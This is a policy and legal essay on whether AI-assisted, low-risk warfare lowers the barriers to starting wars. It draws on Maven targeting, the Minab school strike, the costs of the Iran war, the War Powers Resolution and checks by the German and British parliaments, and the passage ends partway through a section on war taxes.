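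Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. Arquilla doubts that they had time to do it properly. He calculates that at about 500 targets a day, each got just under three minutes. That assumes officers considered one target at a time, but many people would have worked in parallel. CSIS argues that faster targeting need not be less careful, because analysts used to spend most of their time collecting data. Maven's first director put the figure at 97%.

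Maven's labels are not very reliable, however. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven has probably improved since then, but a person with a few minutes to check a label needs to know how often the labels are wrong.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other counts range from about 150 to more than 170.

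The cause was at least partly outdated information. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard base, and American records still listed the site as military. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes satellite images that show the school and the base sharing a compound in 2013, but separated by a fence in 2016, with a separate entrance for the school. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

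AI's role in the error is less clear, and the reporting has changed over time. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts and thought AI might have prevented the strike, since software can compare old and new satellite images, and even an internet search would have found the school.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what people involved in the Pentagon's internal review were telling Bloomberg by the autumn. They said that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended attacking, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information, according to American reporting relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix, 2026). Palantir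 replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data.

These accounts are compatible. People left the wrong label in the database, Maven passed it on, and other people relied on Maven to catch mistakes. Nobody has reported that software ordered the attack. It is unclear whether a slower process would have caught the error, because the wrong label would still have been there. Bloomberg also reported that no specialist in civilian harm had assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts.

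Reports also differ about how the language model Claude was used in targeting. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not create targets directly but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, and Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. If so, they presumably thought the findings could lose the administration votes. A leader who promotes AI warfare as precise risks the backlash over civilian deaths that Walsh and Schulzke found in their experiments.

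### The promise of a quick victory

The prospect of a quick victory may tempt leaders more than the prospect of keeping their soldiers safe. A leader who expects to win in days expects to lose less in every way, including money, trade and political support.

Earlier presidents do not seem to have expected a war with Iran to be cheap. ACOUP's *Miscellanea* (2026), a post on a history blog, argues that any lasting change to the Iranian regime would have been very expensive, and that no president could have persuaded Americans it was worth the expense, so they tried to contain Iran instead. On this account, the expected length and cost of the war held them back, and weapons that only made soldiers safer would not have changed that.

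The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that Donald Trump believed an air campaign alone could achieve enormous goals, and that analysts had encouraged him by promising a "sharp and short" war. There is no good evidence that AI persuaded him. Presidents hoped to win wars from the air long before AI, and the quick capture of Venezuela's president in January may have encouraged Trump more than AI did. But the ability to hit 1,000 targets in a day makes a promise of quick victory easier to believe.

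Leaders decide whether to start a war based on the consequences they expect. AI could therefore make diversionary wars more likely if leaders believe that a war fought with it would do them little political damage, even if they are wrong.

Matthew Ridgway, the American army chief, complained about similar optimism in 1954, when President Eisenhower was considering a limited intervention to rescue French forces at Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam. Ridgway was amazed that Washington had so soon forgotten the lesson of Korea, that air and naval power could not win a war alone. Eisenhower did not intervene.

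### Ukraine and the need for soldiers

Both sides in Ukraine use drones in huge numbers, and the war has still killed and wounded soldiers on a scale that Europe had not seen since 1945. In January 2026, CSIS researchers estimated the casualties up to the end of 2025:

| | Killed, wounded and missing | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Nearly 1.2 million | Up to 325,000 |
| Ukraine | 500,000–600,000 | 100,000–140,000 |

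The fighting continued in 2026, so the totals are now higher. Ukrainian officials said in 2025 that drones were causing about 70% of casualties. Drones give their operators some protection but make the battlefield deadlier for everyone else. Neither army has found a way to take or hold ground without infantry. Arquilla notes that Russian troops have recently advanced more slowly than the British did at the Somme in 1916.

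In *Ghost in the Machine*, Ferguson (2025) argues that Western governments have too much faith in replacing soldiers with machines. He expects such wars to be just as messy, easier to start, and harder to finish. If fewer of a country's own soldiers died, its public would put less pressure on the government to stop. The aim would still be to kill people, because losing machines does much less to break a country's will to fight. He also notes that Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with only about 150,000 troops, while the Soviet Union used four times as many in 1968 to subdue Czechoslovakia, a country about a fifth the size.

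Ferguson is mainly concerned with wars between major powers in which at least one country's survival is at stake. A leader looking for a diversion would normally choose a much smaller war. But the size of the Russian force that invaded Ukraine suggests that Vladimir Putin also expected a small war, and how long a war lasts depends partly on how long the enemy keeps fighting.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay gives another reason to doubt that AI makes war easy. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he argues that AI works well where there is plenty of good data and people agree on what they want from it. Businesses often have both because they operate within stable institutions. In war, the enemy hides and deceives, conditions change, and parts of the same army may disagree about its goals.

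Minab fits Lindsay's argument well. The United States had the correct information about the school, but its organisations had not connected that information to the system that chose targets. Keeping such data current takes many people and patient work, which is easy to neglect when a small team seems able to do the work of 2,000.

### How the other side answers

An enemy that cannot reach the attacker's soldiers has to attack something else. Gartzke developed this idea in 2019 from the bargaining model of war, in which fighting reveals how strong and determined each side is until they can agree on terms. A rich country values its soldiers' lives very highly, so it reveals little about its determination if it risks only machines. Gartzke therefore expects automated wars to be more frequent, because they risk fewer soldiers' lives, and less decisive.

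When only one side has the machines, the weaker side gains little by destroying them, since the stronger side can replace them. Erik Lin-Greenberg's wargames seem to support this, because the American officers who took part did not want to fight over a lost drone. Gartzke expects the weaker side to attack leaders, supply lines, allies and civilians instead. These attacks may not have to do much harm, because a government that chose to fight with machines may not care much about the dispute. Gartzke cites the precedent of Somalia in 1993, where the deaths of 18 American soldiers persuaded Bill Clinton to withdraw.

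The stronger side may also end up attacking civilians. If it destroys the enemy's machines and the enemy still refuses to give in, it has to threaten something the enemy values more. Britain and the United States built heavy bombers before the Second World War partly to avoid the casualties of trench warfare. When they found they could seldom hit precise targets, they bombed cities.

There are already signs of such a shift. Ferguson mentions that in 2024 American and German intelligence agencies foiled a Russian plot to kill the head of a German arms company that was supplying Ukraine.

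Gartzke does not expect more war everywhere. Where the result is obvious in advance, the weaker side may concede, while stronger countries start to use force in places that were not previously worth the risk. He also suggests that cheap ground robots could make occupying foreign territory attractive again, which until now has required large numbers of troops. Occupation threatens small countries more directly than air strikes do, though no army has yet shown that robots can carry it out.

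Gartzke thinks the same robots could make repression at home easier. A government that can put down protests with machines has less need to distract the protesters with a war, which complicates the argument about diversion.

The Iran war partly supports Gartzke's prediction. Iran attacked bases, allies and shipping, which were easier to reach, rather than trying to defeat American air power directly. But it did not cause mass casualties among American civilians, and did not need to, because it could hurt them by raising the price of oil.

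### What the closed strait cost

In early June, when the ceasefire was two months old, Brookings' *The political consequences of the Iran war* (2026) described what the war and Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz had cost Americans:

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Oil | Above $100 a barrel |
| Prices that American businesses paid | Up 6% in a year, including 1.4% in April alone |
| Consumer prices | Up 3.8% in a year, the fastest rise in three years |
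| Announced military cost | $29 billion |
| Extra military funding | The administration floated a $200 billion request, then withdrew it |

Trucks carry more than 70% of goods in the United States, so more expensive diesel raised the prices of many goods besides fuel. Farmers paid more for fertiliser just as spring planting began. Consumer prices rose enough to wipe out a year's growth in real wages. The war clearly added to this inflation but did not cause all of it, since prices were already rising and the administration had imposed large tariffs.

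Brookings expects the true military cost to be much higher than $29 billion, because the United States has to replace weapons, repair damaged bases and maintain ships that have been at sea too long. That figure also predates the renewed fighting in July. Even so, $29 billion is only about $220 per American household and the government can borrow it, so voters are much more likely to notice the price of petrol.

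Higher prices also affect far more people than military deaths do. By the end of October, 23 Americans had died in the war, and their families and communities bore most of that loss, but almost every voter paid more for fuel and food. A low-casualty war can therefore still hurt a leader badly at home, and may do so faster than slowly mounting deaths would.

The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, says cheap drones and precision missiles let Iran impose disproportionate costs on the United States and its allies. Iran only had to make the Strait of Hormuz too dangerous for commercial ships and their insurers, not defeat the US Navy. Brookings cites American intelligence assessments that Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the strait and kept about 70% of its pre-war missiles.

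Few countries can do what Iran did, because few control a shipping route that the world depends on. Venezuela had no comparable route to close when American forces captured its president. The Iran war shows that the target's geography and weapons can affect the cost of a war more than the attacker's technology does. But a careful leader could choose a target that cannot retaliate this way, so the Iran war does not show that every AI-fought war will be expensive.

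### Did AI make air power work?

Arquilla argues that strategic air power failed yet again in the Iran campaign, where faster targeting with AI did not make the government submit. By strategic air power he means bombing a country's homeland to make its government give in, rather than supporting troops in battle. The United States dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than fell on Nazi Germany and still lost. In Afghanistan in 2001, the Taliban held out through weeks of strategic bombing and fell only after American aircraft began supporting local fighters on the ground. Arquilla acknowledges that 78 days of bombing helped persuade Serbia to leave Kosovo in 1999.

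The most credible opposing evidence comes from critics of the war. An essay published by the MIT Center for International Studies is sceptical of the American way of war but grants that the campaign weakened Iran's conventional forces and damaged its nuclear programme, and that air and missile defences in the region worked well, at a high cost. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* calls the campaign tactically impressive. The chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the AI system, went further and told Bloomberg TV that AI had made the operation "substantially more productive", according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026).

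Arquilla and these writers disagree less than they seem to. The United States hit a great many targets quickly and did real damage, some of which Iran repaired within months, but the bombing did not force Iran to reopen the strait or accept American terms. AI made air forces better at hitting targets, which they already did well. There is little sign that it helped them force an enemy to concede, which they have usually failed to do.

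A leader who wants only to punish an enemy or announce the destruction of a military base might be satisfied with that result, but it is a poor one for a leader who has promised to change a government or end a threat for good.

Arquilla thinks AI is much more useful for supporting forces on the ground, as in Ukraine. If he is right, the most effective use of AI in war still requires soldiers on the ground. They need not be the attacker's own, as the Afghan example shows, but a leader without willing local allies would have to send troops or accept a less decisive result.

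### Can cheap force make a threat credible?

Cheap weapons also affect the threats governments make before a war. The target has to judge whether a threat is a bluff, and according to Sterbenz and Trager, that judgment depends on whether the target can hit back.

Suppose that a country has an 80% chance of winning a prize in a war that would cost it 8. It will fight only if it values the prize at more than 10, because 80% of 10 is 8. A country that values the prize at 9 would be bluffing if it threatened war, but it might spend almost 9 on troop movements to make the bluff work. A country therefore has to spend about 10 on its threat to prove that it is serious.

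If autonomous weapons cut the cost of the war from 8 to 2, any country that values the prize at more than 2.5 will fight, and spending 2.5 is enough to convince its opponent that it will. A strong country can then credibly threaten a weak one just by moving drones to the border. It also becomes willing to fight over things it used to ignore, so Sterbenz and Trager expect strong countries to make more threats over minor issues.

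If the enemy has missiles that can reach the attacker's cities, the war would still cost 8, whatever weapons the attacker used. Moving drones costs much less than 10, so a bluffer could do it too, which makes it weak evidence that a leader will fight. Older signals that put soldiers in danger may even become more convincing, because they will be rarer.

Gartzke is more pessimistic about threats against weak targets. A country that sends only machines may be showing that it does not care enough to send soldiers, so the weaker side may try to outlast it.

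Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, had already argued in *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2018) that a threat can be credible because it is easy to carry out. Drones let a country keep up an attack for years and punish particular people with near certainty, and the enemy knows this. Zegart also surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that costly signals were less convincing than theorists had assumed. Sterbenz and Trager largely agree with her, but they think that countries will still send costly signals and that these will need to cost less.

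The Iran war was not a clean test of either theory. The United States built up its forces beforehand, an expensive signal that Iran had every reason to believe, but Iran still did not concede enough to prevent an attack. A credible threat does not help if the target would rather fight than accept the demand.

Iran's threat to shipping fits Zegart's argument better than anything the Americans did. Its drones and missiles were cheap, and it could keep using them for months, so shipping companies took the threat seriously. Cheap, sustainable force may be as useful to the country under attack as to the leader who attacks it.

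A leader who wants the war itself has no use for a convincing threat, because the target might give in.

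## Can legislatures stop a war that puts few soldiers at risk?

A leader who wants a war for domestic reasons may attack even if the target offers concessions. In a democracy, the legislature is the obvious body to prevent such a war. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without asking it. Congress tried to regain control in 1973 with the War Powers Resolution, which limits unauthorised fighting to 60 days. The limit applies only to "hostilities", and two administrations have argued that this word does not cover a campaign in which the enemy has little chance of killing Americans.

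### How the War Powers Resolution works

Congress passed the law over Richard Nixon's veto near the end of the Vietnam War, after he had bombed Cambodia without its approval. It is supposed to work like this:

1. The president reports to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent.
2. The report starts a 60-day clock. If the president does not file one, the clock starts when the report was due.
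3. When the 60 days run out, the president must stop using the forces unless Congress has declared war or passed a law authorising the fighting. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need them to leave safely.
4. Congress can order an earlier withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president cannot veto.

The Supreme Court undermined Congress's power to order an early withdrawal in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The House had used a similar power to overrule the attorney general, who had let a student facing deportation stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change legal obligations only by passing a measure through both chambers and giving the president a chance to veto it. Most lawyers think the same reasoning makes a concurrent resolution to end a war non-binding, though no court has ruled on that. Congress then created a fast procedure,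 only in the Senate, for joint resolutions, which can become law but which the president can veto.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so a president can keep fighting with the support of 34 senators or 146 House members, even if everyone else in Congress wants to stop. Two former government lawyers point out in Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) that this reverses the Constitution's arrangement, under which a president needs a majority of Congress to start a war.

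As a result, the 60-day limit matters more, because it takes effect without a vote. But presidents have usually avoided starting the clock by not specifying which kind of report they are filing. The law also requires a report when troops equipped for combat enter a foreign country, and that kind has no time limit. Grimmett (1999), in *The War Powers Resolution*, counted 76 reports in the law's first 25 years. Only one cited the clause that starts the clock, and it concerned the American ship that Cambodia seized in 1975, when the military operation was already over.

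### How "hostilities" came to depend on danger

The law does not define "hostilities." The House committee that drafted it wrote in its report that it chose the word because it was somewhat broader than "armed conflict." The committee meant it to include a confrontation in which nobody had fired yet but there was a clear danger of armed conflict.

The executive branch soon adopted a narrower meaning of "hostilities." In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser told Congress that the word meant American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units, and that imminent hostilities meant a serious risk to American forces from enemy fire. A missile strike on people who cannot shoot back is arguably not an exchange of fire, although the lawyers were presumably not considering drones when they wrote the definition.

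Barack Obama's administration went further during the NATO bombing of Libya in 2011. It had reported the operation to Congress as usual, but when the 60 days ran out it neither stopped nor asked for authorisation. Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, defended this to the Senate as the State Department's legal adviser. The argument, which the administration limited to the facts of the Libyan operation, combined four factors:

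- The mission was limited, with American forces supporting NATO in carrying out a UN resolution.
- American forces had little exposure to harm, partly because there were no ground troops.
- The risk of escalation was low, again because there were no ground troops.
- The military means were limited to suppressing air defences and a small number of Predator drone strikes.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which normally settles such questions for the government, had disagreed. Many senators also disagreed and complained that the argument made Congress "irrelevant", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senators turn up heat over legality of Libya action* (2011). The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a text stating that the Libyan operations, including the drone strikes, were hostilities, but it never became law.

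Donald Trump's administration dropped most of the qualifications. On September 2, 2025 the United States began killing people on boats that it accused of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, and later in the Pacific. Trump reported the first strike to Congress two days later, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit expired on November 3. By then the United States had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people. An unnamed senior official told the Washington Post that the law concerned "placing U.S. service-members in harm's way", and that drones launched from ships carried out most of the strikes, with the ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American. By this reasoning, the campaign did not amount to hostilities and could continue indefinitely.

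The four readings give different answers about a campaign of remote strikes:

| Who | What makes an operation "hostilities" | Remote strikes on people who cannot shoot back |
|---|---|---|
| House committee, 1973 | Fighting, or a confrontation with a clear danger of armed conflict | Probably covered |
| State Department, 1975 | American and enemy units exchanging fire | Doubtful |
| Obama administration, 2011 | Four factors together, including danger to American forces | Not covered if the mission, means and risk of escalation are also limited |
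| Trump administration, 2025 | Danger to American service members | Not covered |

The 2025 reading exempts a series of strikes on a weak and disliked target that put few of the attacker's soldiers at risk, the kind of operation that would suit a cautious leader in trouble at home. Under this reading, weapons that protect soldiers would also free a president from the legal time limit, and the law would cover fewer operations as that protection improved.

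### Is the narrow reading right?

Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* argues that strikes from a safe distance can count as hostilities. Besides the committee's explanation of the word, Congress passed the law partly because Nixon was bombing Cambodia, so it is hard to believe that Congress meant to leave out air strikes. Presidents of both parties have also reported such strikes as hostilities. Bill Clinton did so after firing cruise missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, Obama after hitting radar sites in Yemen in 2016, and Trump after striking Syria in 2017 and 2018.

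Trump's report on the first boat strike is probably the most awkward evidence for the administration. American forces had not entered another country, so hostilities were the only plausible reason to file it. Sixty days later, the administration claimed that similar strikes were not hostilities. It also said the United States was in an "armed conflict" with the smugglers, although the House committee had chosen "hostilities" because it was the broader term. Obama's lawyers had a similar problem. FAS, a Washington research group, noted that they accepted that American forces were in an armed conflict in Libya.

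The administration's best argument is about the law's text. Congress voted on that text, not on a committee's explanation of it, and could have defined "hostilities" but did not. The law applies when armed forces "are introduced" into hostilities, which describes a soldier arriving in a battle better than a drone flying over a boat. Congress was reacting to a war that had killed tens of thousands of American soldiers. For half a century, the executive branch has also used a definition based on exchanges of fire, and Congress has never replaced it.

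The Cambodian example does not entirely defeat this argument, because the aircraft over Cambodia had crews who could have died. It shows that Congress meant to cover bombing, but not that anyone had considered bombing without risk to crews. The committee's explanation is better evidence, because it defines hostilities by the danger of a conflict, and a country can cause a conflict by remote control. On balance, the broad reading of what Congress intended seems right. But no court has chosen between the two readings, and in practice the president's lawyers decide.

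### The Venezuela opinion

The War Powers Resolution limits how long a president can fight without authorisation. Whether the president may start fighting without it is a separate constitutional question, and government lawyers also consider expected casualties when answering it. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, a president may use force without Congress if it serves an important national interest and if its expected nature, scope and duration fall short of "war in the constitutional sense". To judge this, the lawyers consider the use of ground troops, the risk of escalation and the number of Americans who might die.

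In December 2025 the office applied this test to the planned raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The raid involved more than 150 aircraft and a special forces team, against as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites. The lawyers wrote that even losing the entire strike force would probably not amount to the "sustained casualties" of a constitutional war, and cited 40,934 casualties in Vietnam for comparison.

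Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers* finds this comparison strange, because Congress passed the War Powers Resolution to prevent another Vietnam. It also objects to how the lawyers combined older opinions. One had allowed ground troops in Haiti in 1994 partly because no bombing would precede them, and another had allowed the bombing of Libya in 2011 partly because no invasion would follow. The Venezuelan raid involved both bombing and ground troops. The lawyers addressed the danger of escalation by citing assurances that the government had no contingency plan for heavy losses or unrest. That reasoning gives officials a reason not to make such a plan.

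No American died in the raid. If risking 150 aircraft does not make an operation a war, a campaign by uncrewed aircraft could hardly count as one, however many foreigners it killed. Escalation is also part of the lawyers' test, so an attack on a country that could retaliate against American cities might still qualify as a war, but an attack on a small country that could not hit back would not.

### Iran and the restarted clock

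The administration argued that the fighting in the war on Iran had stopped. It could hardly describe the war as safe, since 13 American service members had died in it by early May. Trump had reported the attack to Congress on March 2, so the 60-day limit ended on May 1. That day he wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since he ordered a ceasefire on April 7, and that the hostilities had "terminated".

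The United States was still using force against Iran. Its navy had been blockading Iran's ports since April 13, and on April 19 it had fired on and disabled an Iranian ship. The Supreme Court had treated a blockade as an act of war during the Civil War. On the day of the letter, Trump told an audience in Florida, "We're in a war". On May 4, American forces began helping merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz and destroyed six Iranian speedboats. The top American general said the next day that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire.

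Earlier presidents had also stopped and restarted the clock. Ronald Reagan treated clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988 as separate incidents, each with its own report, and Joe Biden did the same with strikes on Iran-backed militias. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, calls this "salami-slicing". Anderson (2026) writes in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* that previous administrations generally made this argument only for clashes that they could present as independent, with no clear expectation of more. Trump, however, was repeatedly threatening to resume the bombing.

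CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers* (2026) reported on the letter in which Trump notified Congress that he had restarted the war in July. If this was a new war, it had a new 60-day limit, which would have run out in the first half of September. Remote warfare makes it easier to claim that one war has ended and another has begun, because air and missile strikes can stop for weeks and then resume. An army inside Iran would have been in danger every day, so a president could not easily have claimed that hostilities had ended.

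### What Congress's votes could do

Members of Congress forced one vote after another on the war. The main ones were:

| Date (2026) | Chamber | Result for those who wanted to end the war |
|---|---|---|
| April 16 | House | Lost, 213–214 |
| April 30 | Senate | Lost, 47–50 |
| May 19 | Senate | Won, 50–47, but only to bring a measure out of committee |
| June 3 | House | Won, 215–208 |
| Mid-June | Senate | Lost, 47–48 |
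| June 23 | Senate | Won, adopting the measure the House had passed on June 3 |
| July | Senate | Lost by one vote |
| September 24 | Senate | Lost, 49–50 |
| November | Senate | Lost, 48–51 |

The concurrent resolution that both chambers adopted in June directed Trump to remove American forces from hostilities against Iran, except those needed to defend the United States or an ally from imminent attack. According to Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, Congress had never before successfully used this part of the War Powers Resolution. Trump could not veto the June measure, but under *Chadha* it probably did not bind him either. He resumed the bombing about two weeks later.

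A resolution passed by both chambers may still have some legal weight. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, points out that the executive branch bases its claim to use force without Congress's approval partly on Congress's long habit of not objecting, and such a resolution is a clear objection. Under a 1952 Supreme Court opinion that judges still use, a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. Some courts have also suggested they might hear a war powers case if Congress and the president were openly at an impasse.

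Senators usually vote on joint resolutions, because the Senate has a fast procedure for them. These would bind the president if they became law. But the Senate votes that failed by a vote or two would not have ended the war even if they had passed, since most were on whether to advance a measure. The House would still have had to pass it, and Trump would almost certainly have vetoed it. DeCamp (2026), in *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*, adds that the September defeat did not cancel the resolution adopted in June. That defeat and the one in November may each have made the June resolution easier for Trump to ignore.

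The Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, expects this to do less to end the war than voters might think, because the Democrats will still be short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Their best chance is to attach limits on the war to bills that Trump needs, such as the annual defence bills. Opponents of American involvement in the war in Yemen did this during Trump's first term, after failing to override his veto.

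### Can courts step in?

Courts could in theory enforce the 60-day limit, but judges have dismissed every such lawsuit without deciding whether the president broke the law. One obstacle is standing, the rule that only people who have suffered a concrete injury can sue. Individual members of Congress generally do not qualify. Anderson thinks the strongest plaintiffs are soldiers whom the president has sent into danger, and courts accepted such plaintiffs during the Vietnam War.

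Keeping soldiers safer also makes it harder to challenge a war in court. In 2016 a judge dismissed a soldier's challenge to American operations in Syria because the soldier had not based his claim on the risk of being hurt or killed. A drone pilot based in the United States could not easily claim that risk. Others could sue, though their claims would be less convincing. California and Virginia, for example, could argue that a war harms them because they may have to make their universities refund tuition to students whom the military calls up, but a war that needs few people would lead to few refunds.

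### Do failed votes restrain presidents anyway?

Most political scientists who study Congress think it restrains presidents more than its legislative record suggests. William Howell and Jon Pevehouse counted American uses of force in each quarter from 1945 to 2000. They found that presidents used major force less often when their own party was weaker in Congress, but they found no such relationship for minor uses of force.

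This suggests that Congress may do little to prevent low-casualty wars. Presidents seem to take Congress into account when an operation is large enough to cause them trouble later. If remote weapons let a president achieve with a small operation what used to require a large one, more decisions will involve the small operations on which Congress made no difference. The study ends before armed drones came into use, so it cannot show whether this has happened.

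Douglas Kriner argued in a 2010 book that opposition in Congress makes wars shorter. Hearings and votes make it politically harder to continue a war, partly by turning the public against it, and they show the enemy that the president may not be able to keep fighting. Even a failed vote puts criticism of the president in the news, which Richard Brody thought could prevent a rally in public support.

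The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The 60-day limit gave at least one member of Trump's party a reason to oppose him: Susan Collins, a Republican senator, changed sides on April 30 because the 60 days were about to expire. Anderson also sees signs that the law influenced the administration, which took care to present its operations as complying with it, for instance by describing the escort mission in May as defensive and temporary. But it is hard to tell whether the law changed how Trump fought the war or only how his administration justified it. He called off the escort mission at the request of foreign diplomats, and the votes did not stop him from bombing Iran again.

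Risk to soldiers gives legislators more reason to object to a war but also makes it harder to vote against one that has begun. Voters in 2006 punished members of Congress whose districts had recently lost many soldiers, so a war with few deaths puts less pressure on members to object. But *A Different Way for Congress to Confront the President on War Powers*, in the newsletter Executive Functions, explains that legislators who vote against an ongoing war risk being accused of abandoning the troops. If machines did the fighting, that accusation would be much weaker, and Congress could cut off funding without stranding anyone. Legislators might then be more willing to vote against the war, though they would first have to care enough about it to hold a vote.

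Timing is probably a bigger problem for Congress than a lack of courage. The raid on Venezuela was over before Congress could have reacted. Obama's drone strikes became more frequent in the five weeks before an election, a period well within the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. A president who wants a short boost in popularity does not need to exceed that limit.

### Germany and Britain

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that parliament, the Bundestag, must approve armed deployments abroad, normally before they begin. A 2005 law set out the procedure. The Bundestag can also withdraw its approval at any time.

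German law is better suited than American law to military operations that put few soldiers at risk. The German government needs parliament's approval when soldiers take part in armed operations, or when there is good reason to expect that they will. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court applied this rule to German crew members on unarmed NATO surveillance aircraft that patrolled over Turkey during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nobody had fired at them, but the court held that the government should have asked parliament. A drone crew firing missiles from a safe base would presumably count as taking part too. A weapon that chose its own targets would be a harder case, though a soldier would still have to launch it.

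The Bundestag argued for years about whether Germany should have armed drones. German forces flew unarmed drones in Afghanistan, and supporters of arming them said this would protect German soldiers on the ground. Opponents, including many Social Democrats, feared it would make killing from a distance too easy. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, then part of the governing coalition, blocked the decision. Parliament approved missiles for the drones in April 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. So a legislature delayed a low-casualty weapon out of concern that it would make force easier to use, but gave way when a serious threat appeared.

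Germany's requirement that the Bundestag approve military deployments is a limited check because governments usually control a majority there. The Bundestag has never refused a deployment that a government formally requested. In 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder won approval for sending troops to support the American campaign after September 11 by tying the decision to a vote of confidence in his government. The requirement probably works mainly by discouraging governments from proposing operations that their own members of parliament dislike.

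The British prime minister can legally use force without parliament, but since the vote on Iraq in 2003 governments have accepted a convention that the House of Commons should normally debate a commitment of troops beforehand, except in an emergency. In August 2013 David Cameron asked the Commons to support air strikes on Syria, whose government had used chemical weapons. He lost by 285 votes to 272 and called off British participation. Obama then asked Congress to approve American strikes, found little support, and accepted a Russian proposal to remove the weapons instead.

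The British House of Commons' 2013 vote on Syria is the clearest case of legislators preventing a low-casualty operation. Prime Minister David Cameron planned missile and air strikes that posed little danger to British forces, but members of parliament rejected them, many because they distrusted the case for war after Iraq. The vote suggests that a legislature can stop a war that puts few of its country's soldiers at risk if it votes before the war starts.

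After the defeat, governments sometimes used force without first asking the Commons. In August 2015 a British drone killed a British member of Islamic State in Syria, although the Commons had approved strikes only in Iraq. Theresa May joined American and French strikes on Syria without a vote in 2018, and Rishi Sunak joined American strikes on the Houthis in Yemen without one in 2024. The convention concerned committing troops, and it has been weakest for short operations from a distance, which low-casualty weapons make easier.

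### Would stronger laws help?

Two bills from the early 2020s, the National Security Powers Act in the Senate and a similar bill in the House, would rewrite the War Powers Resolution. Both had some support from both parties. They would make three main changes:

- define hostilities and other key terms;
- shorten the time limit from 60 days to 20;
- cut off funding automatically for fighting that Congress has not authorised, except for genuine defence against an attack.

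The definition of "hostilities" matters most for low-casualty war. The Senate bill's definition covers lethal force by American forces as well as against them, including remote or intermittent force. This would settle the dispute over the boat strikes and make it harder to restart the clock after a pause. It would also cover many small incidents, and Congress might start to approve them routinely if it had to vote on all of them.

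The automatic cut-off would require the president to win a majority in both chambers to continue a war, whereas opponents now need two-thirds of both to stop one against the president's wishes. Officials would have a personal reason to comply, because federal law already forbids them to spend money that Congress has not provided. Congress has cut off funds before, when it forced Nixon to stop bombing Cambodia in 1973.

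Congress can use its control of funding more effectively against big wars than small ones. The Iran war cost tens of billions of dollars, so the administration needed Congress to replace what it had used. A campaign with a few drones against small boats can run for months on money that Congress has already provided. A president's lawyers could also claim that an operation was defensive or not covered by the law, and somebody would still have to take the dispute to court. The House bill would make it easier to do so by giving judges a clearer role.

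A 20-day limit would still not constrain a raid that lasts one night. Reformers writing in Just Security think that a president who is really defending the country needs less than a week to get approval from Congress. Congress declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor, and authorised force three days after September 11.

A president would probably veto any of these changes. Participants in a discussion for congressional staff, summarised in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026), therefore suggested putting smaller changes into the annual defence bill and delaying when they take effect, so that legislators would not have to vote for or against the current president.

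Congress may also approve the war. The authorisation it passed in 2001 has no end date, and presidents have since relied on it for drone strikes in several countries. If a war produced a rally, a vote within 20 days would come when the rally was strongest and the war was hardest to oppose. The war on Iran produced no rally, but Trump's opponents still lost the early votes. By June they had majorities in both chambers. With an automatic cut-off, Trump would probably have had to win back some of those legislators before he could resume the bombing in July.

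## What else could restrain a leader if soldiers are safe?

Congress could not end the war on Iran, and no legislature can vote in time to stop a raid that lasts one night. Other people can still create problems for a leader who starts a war. Voters may have to pay for it, journalists may show what it does, and officers, soldiers or AI companies may refuse to take part. These problems prevent a diversionary war only if the leader expects them.

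### War taxes

A war tax can restrain a leader without making the war more expensive. Voters notice a new tax at once, whereas borrowing spreads the same bill over many years. In the bargaining example, a leader whose private benefit from war was 0.18 attacked once safer soldiers had cut the attacker's cost from 0.10 to 0.02. If a tax raised the cost the leader feels to 0.04, a peaceful deal would be possible again.

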